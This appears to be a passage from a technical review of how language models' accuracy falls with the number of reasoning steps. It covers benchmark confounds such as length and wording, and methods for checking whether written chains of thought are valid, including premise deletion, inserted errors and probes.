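The easiest method is to sort the items of an existing benchmark by their estimated depth. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did this for GSM8K and for MATH, a set of harder mathematics problems, estimating depth by the number of calculator steps on GSM8K and the number of equations on MATH. Three open-weight models answered each problem twice, once directly, with a limit of 32 or 64 tokens that left no room for working, and once with up to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the results for the largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B.

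| Estimated depth | MATH, direct | MATH, written | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.5% | 88.3% | 54.2% | 97.9% |
| 2–3 | 31.0% | 88.4% | 53.8% | 94.8% |
| 4–6 | 21.7% | 85.1% | 18.0% | 91.5% |
| 7 or more | 15.4% | 82.7% | 7.1% | 92.9% |

Accuracy falls sharply with depth when the model answers directly, but hardly changes when it writes out its reasoning. This roughly fits the limit on direct answers, although the deepest groups are small. GSM8K has only 14 items in the last row, and the model got one of them right directly, so its true direct accuracy there could be anywhere from 1% to 31%. Kurtulush also sorted HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by depth, but those figures aren't usable because of a scoring fault. The direct scores average 15.9%, which Kurtulush corrects to 62.2% elsewhere in the paper.

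The main weakness is that nobody changed the depth of any problem. MATH problems with seven equations are different problems from those with one, and probably also involve harder mathematics, larger numbers and longer statements. A model whose accuracy depended on those features, and not on the number of steps, could produce the same table.

The number of equations is also a rough guide to the number of steps. When the models wrote out their reasoning on MATH, their answers averaged 558 tokens at an estimated depth of 1 and 839 tokens at 7 or more. If the deepest problems took seven times as many steps, the answers should have grown by far more than half. Kurtulush acknowledges that the two ways of answering differ in how much computation the model does as well as in whether it can store intermediate results.

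Memorization is another possible cause, since the GSM8K problems have been public for years. Kurtulush reran the models on GSM-Symbolic, which changes the names and numbers in those problems but keeps the arithmetic. Qwen-2.5-32B's direct score fell from 39.9% to 30.4% and its written score from 93.8% to 90.1%. Memorized answers therefore can't explain most of the gap between direct and written answers. But these scores combine all depths, so they don't show why direct answers get worse as depth rises.

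The same difficulty affects tests of the newest models on practical work. In *ProgramDistill*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed features from web applications and had coding agents restore them by studying a working copy. Depth is the number of missing features that build on one another, such as creating a board and then editing a card on it. As depth rose from 1 to 8, GPT-6 Astra's success rate fell from 100% to 64% and Claude Opus 5's from 96% to 32%.

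If Opus 5 had a 96% chance of restoring each of eight features, it would have restored all eight 72% of the time. It did much worse, so the features are harder to restore together than separately. The dependence between them could explain this, but the agents also spent less effort per feature observing the working copy as the tasks deepened, and the deeper workflows tend to come from applications with more code.

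### One program, queries at several depths

A better design keeps the text the same and changes only the question. For example, the ProLong program about Alice's access to the HR portal can also be used to ask whether she is approved for the portal (depth 3), is a verified employee (depth 2) or has passed a background check (depth 1).

Al-Negheimish and colleagues used this idea in a second experiment. They generated 50 programs with a maximum depth of 10 and wrote a provable and an unprovable query for each program at depths 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, for a total of 600 items. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and three Qwen models answered them. The table compares the models' average accuracy on these items with their average accuracy in the original test, which used different programs for each depth.

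| Depth | Original programs, median tokens | Original programs, accuracy | Shared programs, median tokens | Shared programs, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 133 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 85.5% |
| 2 | 197 | 99.1% | 2,604 | 83.3% |
| 4 | 351 | 97.8% | 2,604 | 77.3% |
| 6 | 690 | 89.5% | 2,604 | 76.5% |
| 8 | 1,329 | 84.3% | 2,604 | 74.7% |
| 10 | 2,543 | 69.8% | 2,604 | 68.3% |

The two tests should give similar accuracy at depth 10, where the programs are about equally long, and they do. At depth 0, the model only has to check whether a fact is in the program, yet accuracy drops by nearly 14 points when the text is twenty times longer. Within the shared programs, accuracy falls another 17 points from depth 0 to depth 10, although the text is the same. So a little under half of the original 29-point fall seems to come from length alone.

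Al-Negheimish and colleagues also ran a regression to estimate how much length and depth each matter when the other stays the same. Taken at face value, the results on the original data would mean that depth hardly matters. The coefficient for length was −1.48, and the one for depth was −0.15, too small to distinguish from zero.

But depth and length had a correlation of 0.97 in those data, so only about 6% of the variation in depth was independent of length (1 − 0.97²). The data included almost no long, shallow programs or short, deep ones, so small chance variations could shift the estimated effect from one factor to the other. In the shared programs, the correlation was practically zero, and the coefficients were −0.54 for length and −0.36 for depth, both clearly different from zero.

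These coefficients describe changes in the odds, meaning the number of right answers per wrong one. Raising a factor by one standard deviation multiplies the odds by e to the power of its coefficient. This multiplier is 0.58 for length and 0.70 for depth. One standard deviation of depth is about 3.4 levels, so going from depth 0 to depth 10 multiplies the odds by e^(−0.36 × 10/3.4), or 0.35. An accuracy of 85.5% means odds of 5.9 to 1. Multiplying by 0.35 gives about 2.1 to 1, or 67%, close to the 68.3% in the table.

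Al-Negheimish and colleagues conclude that length and depth have comparable effects. That holds for these 50 programs but not for the models in general, because a coefficient per standard deviation depends on how much the factor varies, and all 50 programs have the same maximum depth. If the set had included some 60,000-token programs, one standard deviation of length would have been a far larger change.

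In this experiment, the number of premises also increases with depth. A depth-0 query needs one fact, while a depth-10 query needs nearly everything in the program, typically about 95 rules and well over a hundred facts. The 17 points therefore measure the combined effect of deeper and larger proofs. To separate the two, an experiment could compare a narrow proof ten levels deep with a broad one that uses the same number of rules in three levels.

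Distractors, by contrast, decrease with depth, since almost the whole program is irrelevant to a shallow query and little of it is irrelevant to the deepest. If irrelevant material makes a query harder, the shallow queries were at a disadvantage, and the effect of proof size and depth is larger than 17 points.

*LooGLE v2* (2025), a benchmark of long real-world texts, includes a similar test on computer code. It reports that accuracy fell consistently as chains of function calls grew from two to four, with 100 problems at each depth and the same input length and format throughout. This supports ProLong's result on another kind of material, but three neighboring depths can't show much about the shape of the accuracy curve.

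The opposite test keeps the number of steps constant and lengthens the text. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), Qwen3-8B had to follow a variable through six steps in texts of different lengths. Its accuracy fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. With only 30 trials at each length, the true figure could be anywhere from 17% to 48%, but even the top of that range is poor. The same model could still retrieve a single item from a fixed position without error at 28,000 tokens. Accuracy can therefore fall without any increase in depth, and a model that passes a simple retrieval test may still fail when each step requires a new search.

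Simple retrieval did worse in ProLong, where accuracy fell even at depth 0. Its lookups are probably harder, because a model has to tell apart facts that look nearly the same. To make the unprovable queries, Al-Negheimish and colleagues added a second copy of the facts, this time about different objects, and altered one fact.

### The same logic in different words

A problem's wording can change accuracy without changing what its proof requires. Juran and colleagues noticed this when they gave 763 FLD×2 problems to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and to gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, both at low reasoning effort. In every problem the premises settled the answer one way or the other, so "neutral" was always wrong. Almost all the errors were "neutral" answers, and they became more common at greater labeled depths.

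Deeper FLD×2 problems also rely more often on a general statement, such as "all A are B". On problems whose proof used one, gpt-oss was right 44% of the time, compared with 77% on the rest. DeepSeek was right 77% and 96% of the time, respectively. Depth could explain part of the difference, but among problems with the same labeled depth, gpt-oss's accuracy was still 20 to 40 points lower when the proof used a general statement.

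The models' replies suggested that the wording of FLD×2 was a reason. Most of its general statements use "some" or "something", as in "something that is shadowed is unplanned". This is meant to apply to everything shadowed, but the models often took it to be about one particular thing, in which case the conclusion really doesn't follow.

To test this explanation, Juran and colleagues reworded 161 problems without changing the logic, for example by replacing "something" with "everything". They gave each model each version three times. Accuracy rose from 59% to 66% for gpt-oss and from 58% to 63% for DeepSeek. Both gains are borderline, with 95% intervals of 0 to 13 points and −1 to 11. Replies to identical prompts varied by about as much from day to day, so they compared only replies from the same day.

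The ambiguous wording probably causes some of the errors, but most of the gap remains. General statements may be harder in themselves, because the model has to work out which individuals they apply to. Either way, an FLD×2 depth curve partly measures how often such statements occur.

Blocksworld planning problems give a more dramatic example from older models. A version called Mystery Blocksworld changes the names but keeps the problems the same. Juran and colleagues confirmed that the two versions match in plan length, mandatory actions and number of possible plans. They cite earlier results in which models from before OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored up to 62.6% on the original and under 5% on the renamed version.

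Those models are long out of date, so we can't infer from their scores how current models would handle the new names. The comparison also measures how much accuracy drops at a given depth, not how steeply it falls as depth increases. Renaming everything makes problems harder at every depth, whereas FLD×2's general statements become more common with depth and can therefore steepen the curve.

### Problems in which every step is mandatory

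Juran and colleagues built problems with certified depth that avoid both the shortcuts and the awkward wording. Every planned step is mandatory, and general statements always use "every", "all" or "no". They tested models on 600 such problems with one to 20 mandatory steps. The table covers the 407 in which the premises prove or contradict the statement.

| Mandatory steps | Problems | gpt-oss-120b, low effort | gpt-oss-120b, high effort | Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, low effort |
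|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 29 | 89% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| 4–7 | 73 | 40% | 45% | 100% | 100% |
| 8–12 | 139 | 13% | 22% | 99% | 100% |
| 13 or more | 166 | 10% | 13% | 95% | 100% |

For gpt-oss, this is the best evidence so far that additional required steps cause errors. Problems with more steps still tend to have more premises, so Juran and colleagues looked separately at problems with fewer than 15 premises. Accuracy on these fell from 58% with up to seven mandatory steps to 17% with 13 or more. In a regression on the high-effort results, the number of steps and the number of premises had nearly equal effects, much as depth and length did in ProLong.

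The last column shows that DeepSeek-V4-Flash made no errors and that Gemma, which is about a quarter the size of gpt-oss, made only about ten. Whatever stops gpt-oss at five or ten steps therefore isn't common to all language models, and size alone doesn't explain it. DeepSeek's perfect score on the 166 deepest problems is compatible with a true accuracy of about 98% or more. No problem had more than 20 mandatory steps, so the test can't show where DeepSeek's accuracy would start to fall.

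DeepSeek's two sets of results also give a sense of how much depth matters compared with other difficulties. It got every problem right when the wording was plain and the proof needed 13 to 20 particular steps, but it got 77% on FLD×2 problems with a general statement, most of which have much shorter proofs. The datasets differ in several ways, but for this model a dozen extra steps lowered accuracy less than whatever else makes FLD×2 hard.

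When gpt-oss made errors, it again answered "neutral". In every error that Juran and colleagues traced by hand, the model reported that a premise was missing when it was in the text. On problems where "neutral" was the right answer, the models scored 97–99%. At 13 steps or more, gpt-oss answered "neutral" to almost everything, which is why its 10% score is far below the 33% expected from guessing among three labels.

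This looks like the behavior in GraphNIAH, where two models did much worse once they could choose "none of these". Perhaps gpt-oss stops searching too soon, although increasing its reasoning effort raised its score on the deepest problems by only three points. Removing the "neutral" option would help show whether it can follow the longer proofs when it has to choose one of the other answers.

### Giving the model the method

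In the experiments so far, the model always had to choose which rule to use next as well as apply it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues removed the choice. They gave models a dictionary in which each five-letter word stands for a number between −99 and 99. In each turn of the conversation, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning and no knowledge beyond what was in the prompt.

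All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But when they answered without reasoning, even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. The models were much more accurate when they only had to look up numbers or only had to add them, so the difficulty lay in combining the two repeatedly.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the conversation went on. Either the growing text was making the task harder, or the models were reacting to their own mistakes. To find out which, the researchers rewrote the conversation history. In some versions all the model's earlier answers were correct, and in others a chosen share were wrong. They then measured accuracy at turn 100 in every version to keep the length the same.

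Sinha, Arun and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start even when given a history without errors, so length itself must have lowered their accuracy. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with an error-free history, but they too made more new errors when the history contained old ones. The researchers call this self-conditioning. A language model learns to continue text in the way it has been going, so a history full of errors makes another error more likely.

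Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models didn't show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked on each new turn without looking back at their old answers, as their written reasoning showed. Deleting older turns from the conversation helped models that didn't reason. Deletion suits a running total, where only the latest value matters, but it could break a deduction that needs a conclusion from fifty steps ago. Telling the models to check their earlier work gave mixed results, partly because the checks used up space and contained mistakes.

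Self-conditioning begins only after the first error, so it doesn't change how many chains are free of errors. But it makes a model that has made an error less likely to correct its reasoning, which further lowers the accuracy of its final answers.

The researchers also put many additions into a single turn and measured the largest number each model could handle with 80% accuracy. When answering directly, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. With reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384 and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 432, all far behind GPT-5. These 2025 models were all given the same simple method, so differences in planning can't explain the gaps between them.

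A network could in principle add a list of numbers in parallel, so Sinha, Arun and colleagues repeated the test with the multiplication of two-by-two matrices, which is harder to do in parallel. The models couldn't multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but with it they could again handle much longer chains.

### Which part of the task fails

A single score for each turn doesn't show what the model got wrong. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) gave Qwen3-8B 400 ledger records, one at a time, with reasoning switched off. For each record the model had to write how many records it had seen, copy a code in capitals and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, it had to report a duplicate instead of copying and adding.

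Over 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the count was never wrong. The error rates for copying and adding stayed roughly constant. Only duplicate recognition clearly got worse, with its error rate rising from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Part of that rise came from the design of the test, which made later steps harder even though every step posed the same task. A code can't repeat after 300 steps until 300 steps have gone by, so the hardest duplicates all came late. For codes that had appeared five or 40 steps earlier, the model missed no more duplicates in the second half than in the first. But it called a new code a duplicate once in the first half and 39 times in the second, perhaps because it had more old codes to confuse with the new one.

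Serval then placed a block of irrelevant text before each record. The count, which had been perfect, was now wrong in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. The number of steps hadn't changed, so depth can't have caused the counting errors.

A follow-up experiment showed that the count depends on the model's own earlier output. Serval secretly raised one of the model's written counts by ten, and in all 20 runs the model continued from the wrong number. When each later message began with a reminder of the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps. Counting is about as simple as a chain of inferences can be, since each value depends only on the one before, but the count stayed correct only as long as the model could pick out the right earlier value to build on.

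### Errors that gather on a few steps

The usual formula for accuracy on long chains assumes that every step is equally likely to go wrong. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested this assumption on two puzzles from the Apple study, the Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping. In Checkers Jumping, red and blue pieces start at opposite ends of a row with one empty cell between them, and must swap places by sliding into the empty cell or jumping over a piece of the other color. With n pieces on each side, this takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves. The prompt explained the best strategy for each puzzle.

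The researchers gave models one position at a time and asked for the next move and the resulting board, repeating this many times per position to get an error rate for every step of the solution. On the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step, in puzzles of up to 12 disks and 4,095 moves. On Checkers Jumping with 12 pieces a side, which takes only 168 moves, its error rate was near zero on most steps but above 50% on a few.

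This difference determines whether voting helps. If a model gets a step wrong 8% of the time and its attempts are independent, a majority of 21 attempts will be wrong about once in seven million steps, and the model would complete all 4,095 moves 99.9% of the time. But if it gets a hard step right only 40% of the time and makes the same mistake every time it fails, adding votes makes the wrong answer more likely to win. A majority of 11 attempts would be right 25% of the time, and a majority of 101 only 2%.

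Average accuracy per step also becomes misleading. If three of the 168 steps have a 40% chance of success and the rest are perfect, the average is 98.9%. Raising that to the 168th power predicts a success rate of 16%, but the real rate would be 0.4³, or 6%.

The hard steps in Checkers Jumping had little to do with strategy, since the models usually chose the right move and then wrote the new board incorrectly. When a move added a red piece to a long row of them, o4-mini tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Transformers are known to have trouble copying long runs of the same symbol. This problem doesn't arise in the Tower of Hanoi, because each disk has its own number. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers pieces too, though they haven't tried it. The hard steps also differed largely from model to model, which is evidence against a limit built into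 the puzzle.

A step can even become easier when the model has more to do. With 15 pieces a side, GPT-5.2 got its hardest step right half the time when it started from that position, but every time when it started two moves earlier. Pushkin and Abbé's method, LEAD, uses this by having the model predict eight moves at once from neighboring positions and combining the predictions. With 13 pieces a side, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs with LEAD and in none with ordinary voting. LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution instead of 1.5 million.

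Larger Checkers Jumping puzzles require more moves, but they also have longer rows of identical pieces, and the models fail because of the rows. A plot of accuracy against the number of moves would show a collapse at around 12 pieces a side, but not why it happens. Deep deduction problems may also contain steps that are hard even in isolation, such as applying a rule with many conditions or distinguishing two facts with nearly the same name. Testing each step of a long proof separately, with all earlier conclusions supplied, would show how much of the fall in accuracy comes from such steps.

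## What the written steps show about the reasoning behind an answer

Pushkin and Abbé looked at the move and the board separately, so they could trace the failures in Checkers Jumping to miswritten boards. A score based only on final answers doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong, and sometimes doesn't show that it went wrong at all.

Answer and chain can disagree in either direction. A model may correctly derive that Bob is rough and therefore green, then write "false" at the end and get no credit for a valid proof. If such slips are about as common after short proofs as after long ones, they lower the whole accuracy curve by a similar proportion. Broken chains that end in the right label do more damage to the evidence, because they become more common with depth. Suppose a model completes a share q of its chains and guesses on balanced yes/no items whenever it fails. Its correct answers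 then consist of q sound chains and (1 − q)/2 lucky guesses, so the share of correct answers that follow a broken chain is

(1 − q) / (1 + q).

If a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and still answers correctly half the time after making an error, the share of its correct answers that come with an invalid proof is 2.5% at 5 steps, 10% at 20 steps and 46% at 100 steps. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of a valid proof on deeper problems.

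### Ways of checking the steps

Tafjord and colleagues scored ProofWriter's proofs separately from its answers. Sanyal, Singh and Ren went further in 2022 with FaiRR, which has three parts. One picks a rule, another picks the facts, and the third writes a conclusion from only that rule and those facts. Each conclusion therefore depends on the sentences the proof cites. Nothing guarantees this for a chatbot's chain of thought, so researchers have to check it afterwards.

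Saparov and He did this for PrOntoQA by translating each written sentence back into logic, which was feasible because the sentences were simple. They classed each step by whether it followed from earlier statements, whether it skipped anything and whether it led towards the answer. Most of the best models' steps were valid. The models failed mainly when several rules applied and they chose one that led away from the answer, often without returning to the correct path. A chain can therefore consist entirely of valid steps and still prove nothing about the query.

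Current models write much more loosely. *ReEfBench* (Fu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to extract the claims from each sentence and separate them from plans. A program then checks whether each claim follows from the premises, so it can accept a valid claim that the reference solution doesn't contain. On 1,000 hand-labeled samples, the extraction had an F1 score of 94.3%, which penalizes both missed and spurious items.

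In these results, the amount a model wrote was a poor guide to how far its deduction got. On problems 11 levels deep, a small DeepSeek R1 model wrote about 6,000 tokens per problem, and its deepest valid claim averaged 4.8 levels deep. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 3,500 tokens and reached 10.3 levels. But the depth of a claim depends only on the premises and rules, so a model that jumps straight to a deep claim gets credit for all the levels it skipped.

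A looser test checks only whether the premises a proof cites are enough to yield the answer. Juran and colleagues applied it to a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters that they had trained to write proofs. After training on problems with certified depth, the model gave the right answer and cited sufficient premises on 63% of new problems, and on 24% of those with 16 or more mandatory steps. After training on ordinary generated problems, the figures were 30% and 2%. Citing the same number of premises at random would have scored 29% overall after the first kind of training and 12% after the second, so part of each score takes no skill. Nobody checked the intermediate steps, so they could all be wrong.

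*DAG-MATH* (Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2026) checks how the steps connect. The model lists the earlier steps that each new step uses, and a derivation passes if its answer is right and every step before the answer is used in a later one. On AIME 2025, a high-school math competition, Gemini 2.5 Flash in thinking mode gave the right answer in 64.0% of attempts, but its derivation passed in only 35.9%.

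A step that nothing else uses may be a valid remark or an extra check, so this gap doesn't show that over a quarter of the attempts contained bad reasoning. The test also doesn't verify that a step follows from the ones it cites, so a model that invents a rule about round people will pass as long as it uses the rule's conclusion and gets the right answer.

The requirement also becomes stricter with depth. In a toy example from the paper, two equally long chains start from the same point, one leading to the right answer and the other to a wrong one. At each step, the model extends one of the two at random. Half of its answers are right at any chain length, but with ten-step chains, only one attempt in 1,024 reaches the right answer without taking any steps along the wrong chain.

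### References and judges that get worse with depth

The simplest check compares the written steps with a stored reference. This is fair when each step has only one correct result, as when a model updates a grid of numbers, but much less fair for deduction. With merging allowed, the chain of five implications discussed earlier has 42 minimal proofs, so a checker with one reference would reject 41 valid proofs. By the same count, ten implications have 16,796 proofs and 20 have more than six billion. Even a problem with a single minimal proof may let a model write its branches in a different order. If the checker doesn't accept these alternatives, the share of proofs it marks as valid will fall with depth even when the model makes no mistakes.

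A language model acting as a judge can accept unfamiliar proofs, but it can also miss errors or see errors that aren't there. BIG-Bench Mistake tests how well a model finds errors by asking it to identify the first wrong step in a written chain. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that GPT-4 found that step in 41% of the logical deduction problems and OpenAI's o3 in 83%. Across the five tasks, o3's accuracy ranged from 64% on sorting words to 92% on tracking shuffled objects.

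Small errors by the judge add up in long proofs. If a judge wrongly rejects 1% of valid steps, it will pass 95% of flawless five-step proofs but only 37% of flawless 100-step proofs. Someone who trusted the judge would conclude that the model reasons badly in long proofs. Researchers can measure the judge's effect by giving it correct proofs of every length along with the model's own.

### Right answers after a wrong step

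The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark checks every step against a reference. Chapra and colleagues report that 14.5% of correct answers came after the written steps had diverged from it. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Task | Correct answers | After a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 251 | 22 | 9% |
| Variables | 552 | 77 | 14% |
| Alliances | 47 | 24 | 51% |
| All | 850 | 123 | 14.5% |

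The share is highest in the hardest task, but it is based on only 47 correct answers, so its 95% interval runs from 37% to 65%. All the models were older and had no specialized reasoning training.

The paper defines a correct trial as one with the right final answer and every step exact, but its accuracy figures also count right answers that followed a wrong step. Applying the definition would lower Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy from 71.2% to 65.5% on the variables task and from 6.2% to under 3% on the alliances task. The per-step accuracies that Chapra and colleagues fitted to these figures are therefore also somewhat too high.

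They describe these cases as lucky guesses, but luck can't explain those on the grid task. Nine numbers can fill a grid in 362,880 ways, so a model that had lost track of them would almost never guess the right arrangement. On the variables task, a later operation may overwrite a wrong value, as happened in the Boxes problems. A model may also correct an error without saying so, or write down one state but use another in the next step. Scoring errors probably aren't the main cause, since human annotators agreed closely with the scoring program about where the steps diverged.

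The alliances task could allow several valid routes to an answer. Chapra and colleagues examined 20 of the roughly 24 suspect answers in the whole benchmark and found no valid alternative route in any of them.

### Whether a model can name the missing fact

In ProLong at depth 22, GPT-5.5 named the altered fact in 34 of its 84 correct "unprovable" answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro named it in about 10 of its 91 (11%).

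DeepSeek's correct answers are especially weak evidence of sound reasoning, because it also rejected 97 of the 100 provable queries. According to Al-Negheimish and colleagues, it justified these rejections by citing arbitrary conditions as unsupported, when the program did support them. Each program has one provable and one unprovable query, so DeepSeek answered both correctly for at most three of the 100 programs.

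For GPT-5.5, the figure of 34 is better read as a minimum. OpenAI's summary of the model's reasoning was vague or gave no reasons in 29 other cases, and the model may have found the fact in some of those too. If what the summaries do say is accurate, the true number is between 34 and 63, or 40% to 75% of the correct answers.

GPT-5.5 was also the judge that sorted these cases, and the researchers checked 10% of the problems by hand. DeepSeek's full reasoning was available, so the right fact had more chances to appear there than in the summary of GPT-5.5's reasoning. The real gap between the two models may therefore be wider than 40% against 11%.

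GPT-5.5 is unlikely to have named the right fact by luck, since the typical program has more than 6,000 facts. But a model could find it without constructing a proof. The unprovable query relies on an altered copy of the provable query's facts, so almost every fact has a counterpart about other objects. A model that compared the two sets could find the fact that doesn't match without applying any rules. Altering several facts that the proof doesn't need would make this shortcut less useful.

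GPT-5.5's errors on provable queries look much like gpt-oss-120b's in the tests with certified depth. The summaries begin the deduction correctly but then describe some fact as missing, or as having no rule to support it, even though the program contains what is needed.

### Deleting a premise

Researchers can also change the problem, for example by deleting a premise, and see whether the answer changes too. This works even when a model answers without writing any steps. The deleted premise must be one that every proof of the statement needs, because otherwise "entailed" could still be the right answer.

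Juran and colleagues avoided this problem by deleting premises they had certified as mandatory. Each of the 201 groups in their test contains an original problem whose statement follows from the premises (correct answer "entailment"), a copy without one mandatory premise ("neutral"), and a copy with the statement negated ("contradiction"). Random guessing would get all three right in about 4% of groups.

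A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, trained to give only the label, got all three right in 18% to 34% of groups, depending on its training data. It typically failed by still answering "entailment" after the premise was removed, and it did the same when the researchers reworded the problems. The model had presumably learned which problems tend to have a proof, without checking whether a given problem had one. RuleTaker's model passed a similar test more often, changing its answer in 81% of cases. We can infer little about today's large models from either result.

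Some larger models make the opposite error, and a test made up only of problems with a missing premise would overrate them. On certified problems with 13 or more mandatory steps, gpt-oss-120b answered "neutral" to almost everything. It would do very well on copies with a missing premise, but it got only 10–13% of the intact problems right, so it could get both versions right in at most 10–13% of pairs. DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved every intact problem and scored 97–99% on neutral ones, so it would pass nearly all such pairs.

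Passing both halves shows that the answer depends on the premise, but not that the model derived the intermediate conclusions in a valid order. A model that only checked whether each rule's conditions appeared somewhere in the text could also detect that one was missing.

### Inserting an error

Another kind of experiment keeps the problem the same but corrupts the reasoning. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the first part of a solution to a GSM8K problem and asked them to finish it. In one version, the supplied part contained a calculation error. The table shows accuracy on 100 problems for some of the models.

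| Model | Correct start | Start with a wrong calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3B | 80% | 22% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95% | 39% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96% | 61% |
| GPT-4o mini | 98% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 99% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 99% |

The average loss was 18 points, and none of the large models lost more than eight. Leaving out steps caused an average loss of only about two points, and adding irrelevant remarks caused a loss of less than one.

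A wrong answer here can come from correct reasoning. In one problem, the supplied text included the false statement 42 + 14 = 54, and the next step was to halve the result. GPT-4o mini answered 27. The right answer is 28, but half of 54 is 27, so the model had continued the chain correctly from the false statement. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash pointed out the "typo" in the supplied text and recalculated. Mistral Large also recalculated, but it said only that it would correct any mistakes and never identified the error.

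The models that recovered were more accurate, but their recovery means the supplied steps didn't determine their answers. They could have solved the question again or recalled a memorized answer. Reporting how often wrong answers match the one the inserted error implies would distinguish models that follow the text from models that are merely confused by it.

Von Recum and colleagues tested whether models could recover from changes to their own reasoning. They used 600 mathematics, 231 science and 326 logic problems that all nine of their open-weight reasoning models had solved. They cut each chain of thought at one of five points, from 10% to 90% of the way through, and made one of seven changes, such as adding a wrong step, a false fact or an unrelated Wikipedia passage. The same model then continued the reasoning eight times, and the researchers counted it as recovered if at least five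 continuations reached the right answer.

Most models recovered almost every time, though the smallest did worst and early changes did more harm than late ones. Two 32-billion-parameter models still recovered more than 99% of the time after five wrong steps in a row, with room to reason between them. Recovery made the reasoning longer. After a wrong step, eight of the models wrote 9% to 32% more, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote several times as much after any change, even a harmless one.

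Accuracy depended most on which model continued the chain. QwQ-32B reached the right answer on 97% of problems when it continued disrupted chains from the weakest model. The weakest model got 67% right when continuing QwQ-32B's chains, hardly more than the 65% it got with its own.

These results give some support to the idea that models repair their mistakes, which would make accuracy fall more slowly as chains get longer. But the researchers tested only problems that the model could already solve, and they didn't sort them by depth. A model that detects an error in a short problem can start again, but after a hundred steps it would have to redo much more work.

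The inserted errors are also easier to detect than the ones that models tend to make on deep deductions. A model can detect an error like "42 + 14 = 54" from the step alone, but a false claim like "No fact establishes this condition" looks like an ordinary step, and the model can detect the error only by searching the whole problem again.

### Whether the text carries the computation

A valid written proof might not be how the model reached its answer, because the network could compute an answer first and then write a plausible argument for it. When Juran and colleagues trained a small model to give the label before the proof, the proof couldn't have helped it choose the label, and its accuracy was the same as with labels alone. Writing the proof first raised accuracy by three points on the kind of logic it had trained on and lowered it by seven on FLD×2.

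On harder tasks, there is good evidence that the text carries intermediate results. In the rotation task described earlier, models that wrote filler of the same length failed almost completely, so the content must have mattered. When Serval secretly changed a number that Qwen3-8B had written, the model continued from the changed number in all 20 runs. If a problem needs more successive operations than one pass through the network can perform, the model has to store results somewhere, most obviously in its own text.

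Written steps are easier to trust when the model can't answer without them. If a model solves 95% of three-step problems directly, it may not need the three steps it writes. If its direct answers to ten-step problems are no better than chance, but 90% are correct when it writes out its reasoning, the written steps probably help produce the answers. Changing individual steps can identify which sentences matter, which this comparison can't do.

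The wording of the steps can matter as well as their logical content. Von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the reasoning so far without changing its meaning, and this lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change they tested. The paraphrases removed expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "let me check", and the models continued in the same confident style, often writing much less. The researchers conclude that doubt is central to recovery.

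That explanation is plausible, but paraphrasing also changed the style in other ways. Adding "Wait" after an inserted wrong step improved recovery on the logic problems by less than one point, although most models had little room to improve. It helped by about 20 points when the researchers had inserted the opening of a chain of thought on an unrelated topic near the start, but by only three when they had inserted a Wikipedia passage there. "Wait" may be more useful to a model that has begun reasoning about the wrong subject than to one that has made a logical error.

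Probes offer a way to look for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some piece of information from a network's internal state. Vompa and Tammet's probes, for example, could tell which intermediate statements were provable while the network was answering directly. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work that found a network of dependencies between steps inside language models before they had written anything. If that holds generally, some of the planning is over before the chain of thought begins, and the text shows only the result. (This Zhang is not the one who studied shortcuts in generated logic problems.)

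Probes can also mislead, because a model may represent information without using it. It may represent "Bob is rough" because "rough" appears near "Bob" in the problem, and then reach its answer another way. A probe with enough capacity may also work out the intermediate conclusion itself from facts in the model's internal state. Researchers can test whether the model uses the conclusion by changing the internal state to represent "Bob is not rough" and checking whether the model still concludes that he is green. If the answer changes as the rules require, and unrelated answers stay the same, the model was probably using that conclusion. To show in this way that a model carries out a full 20-step deduction internally, they would have to repeat the test for each step.
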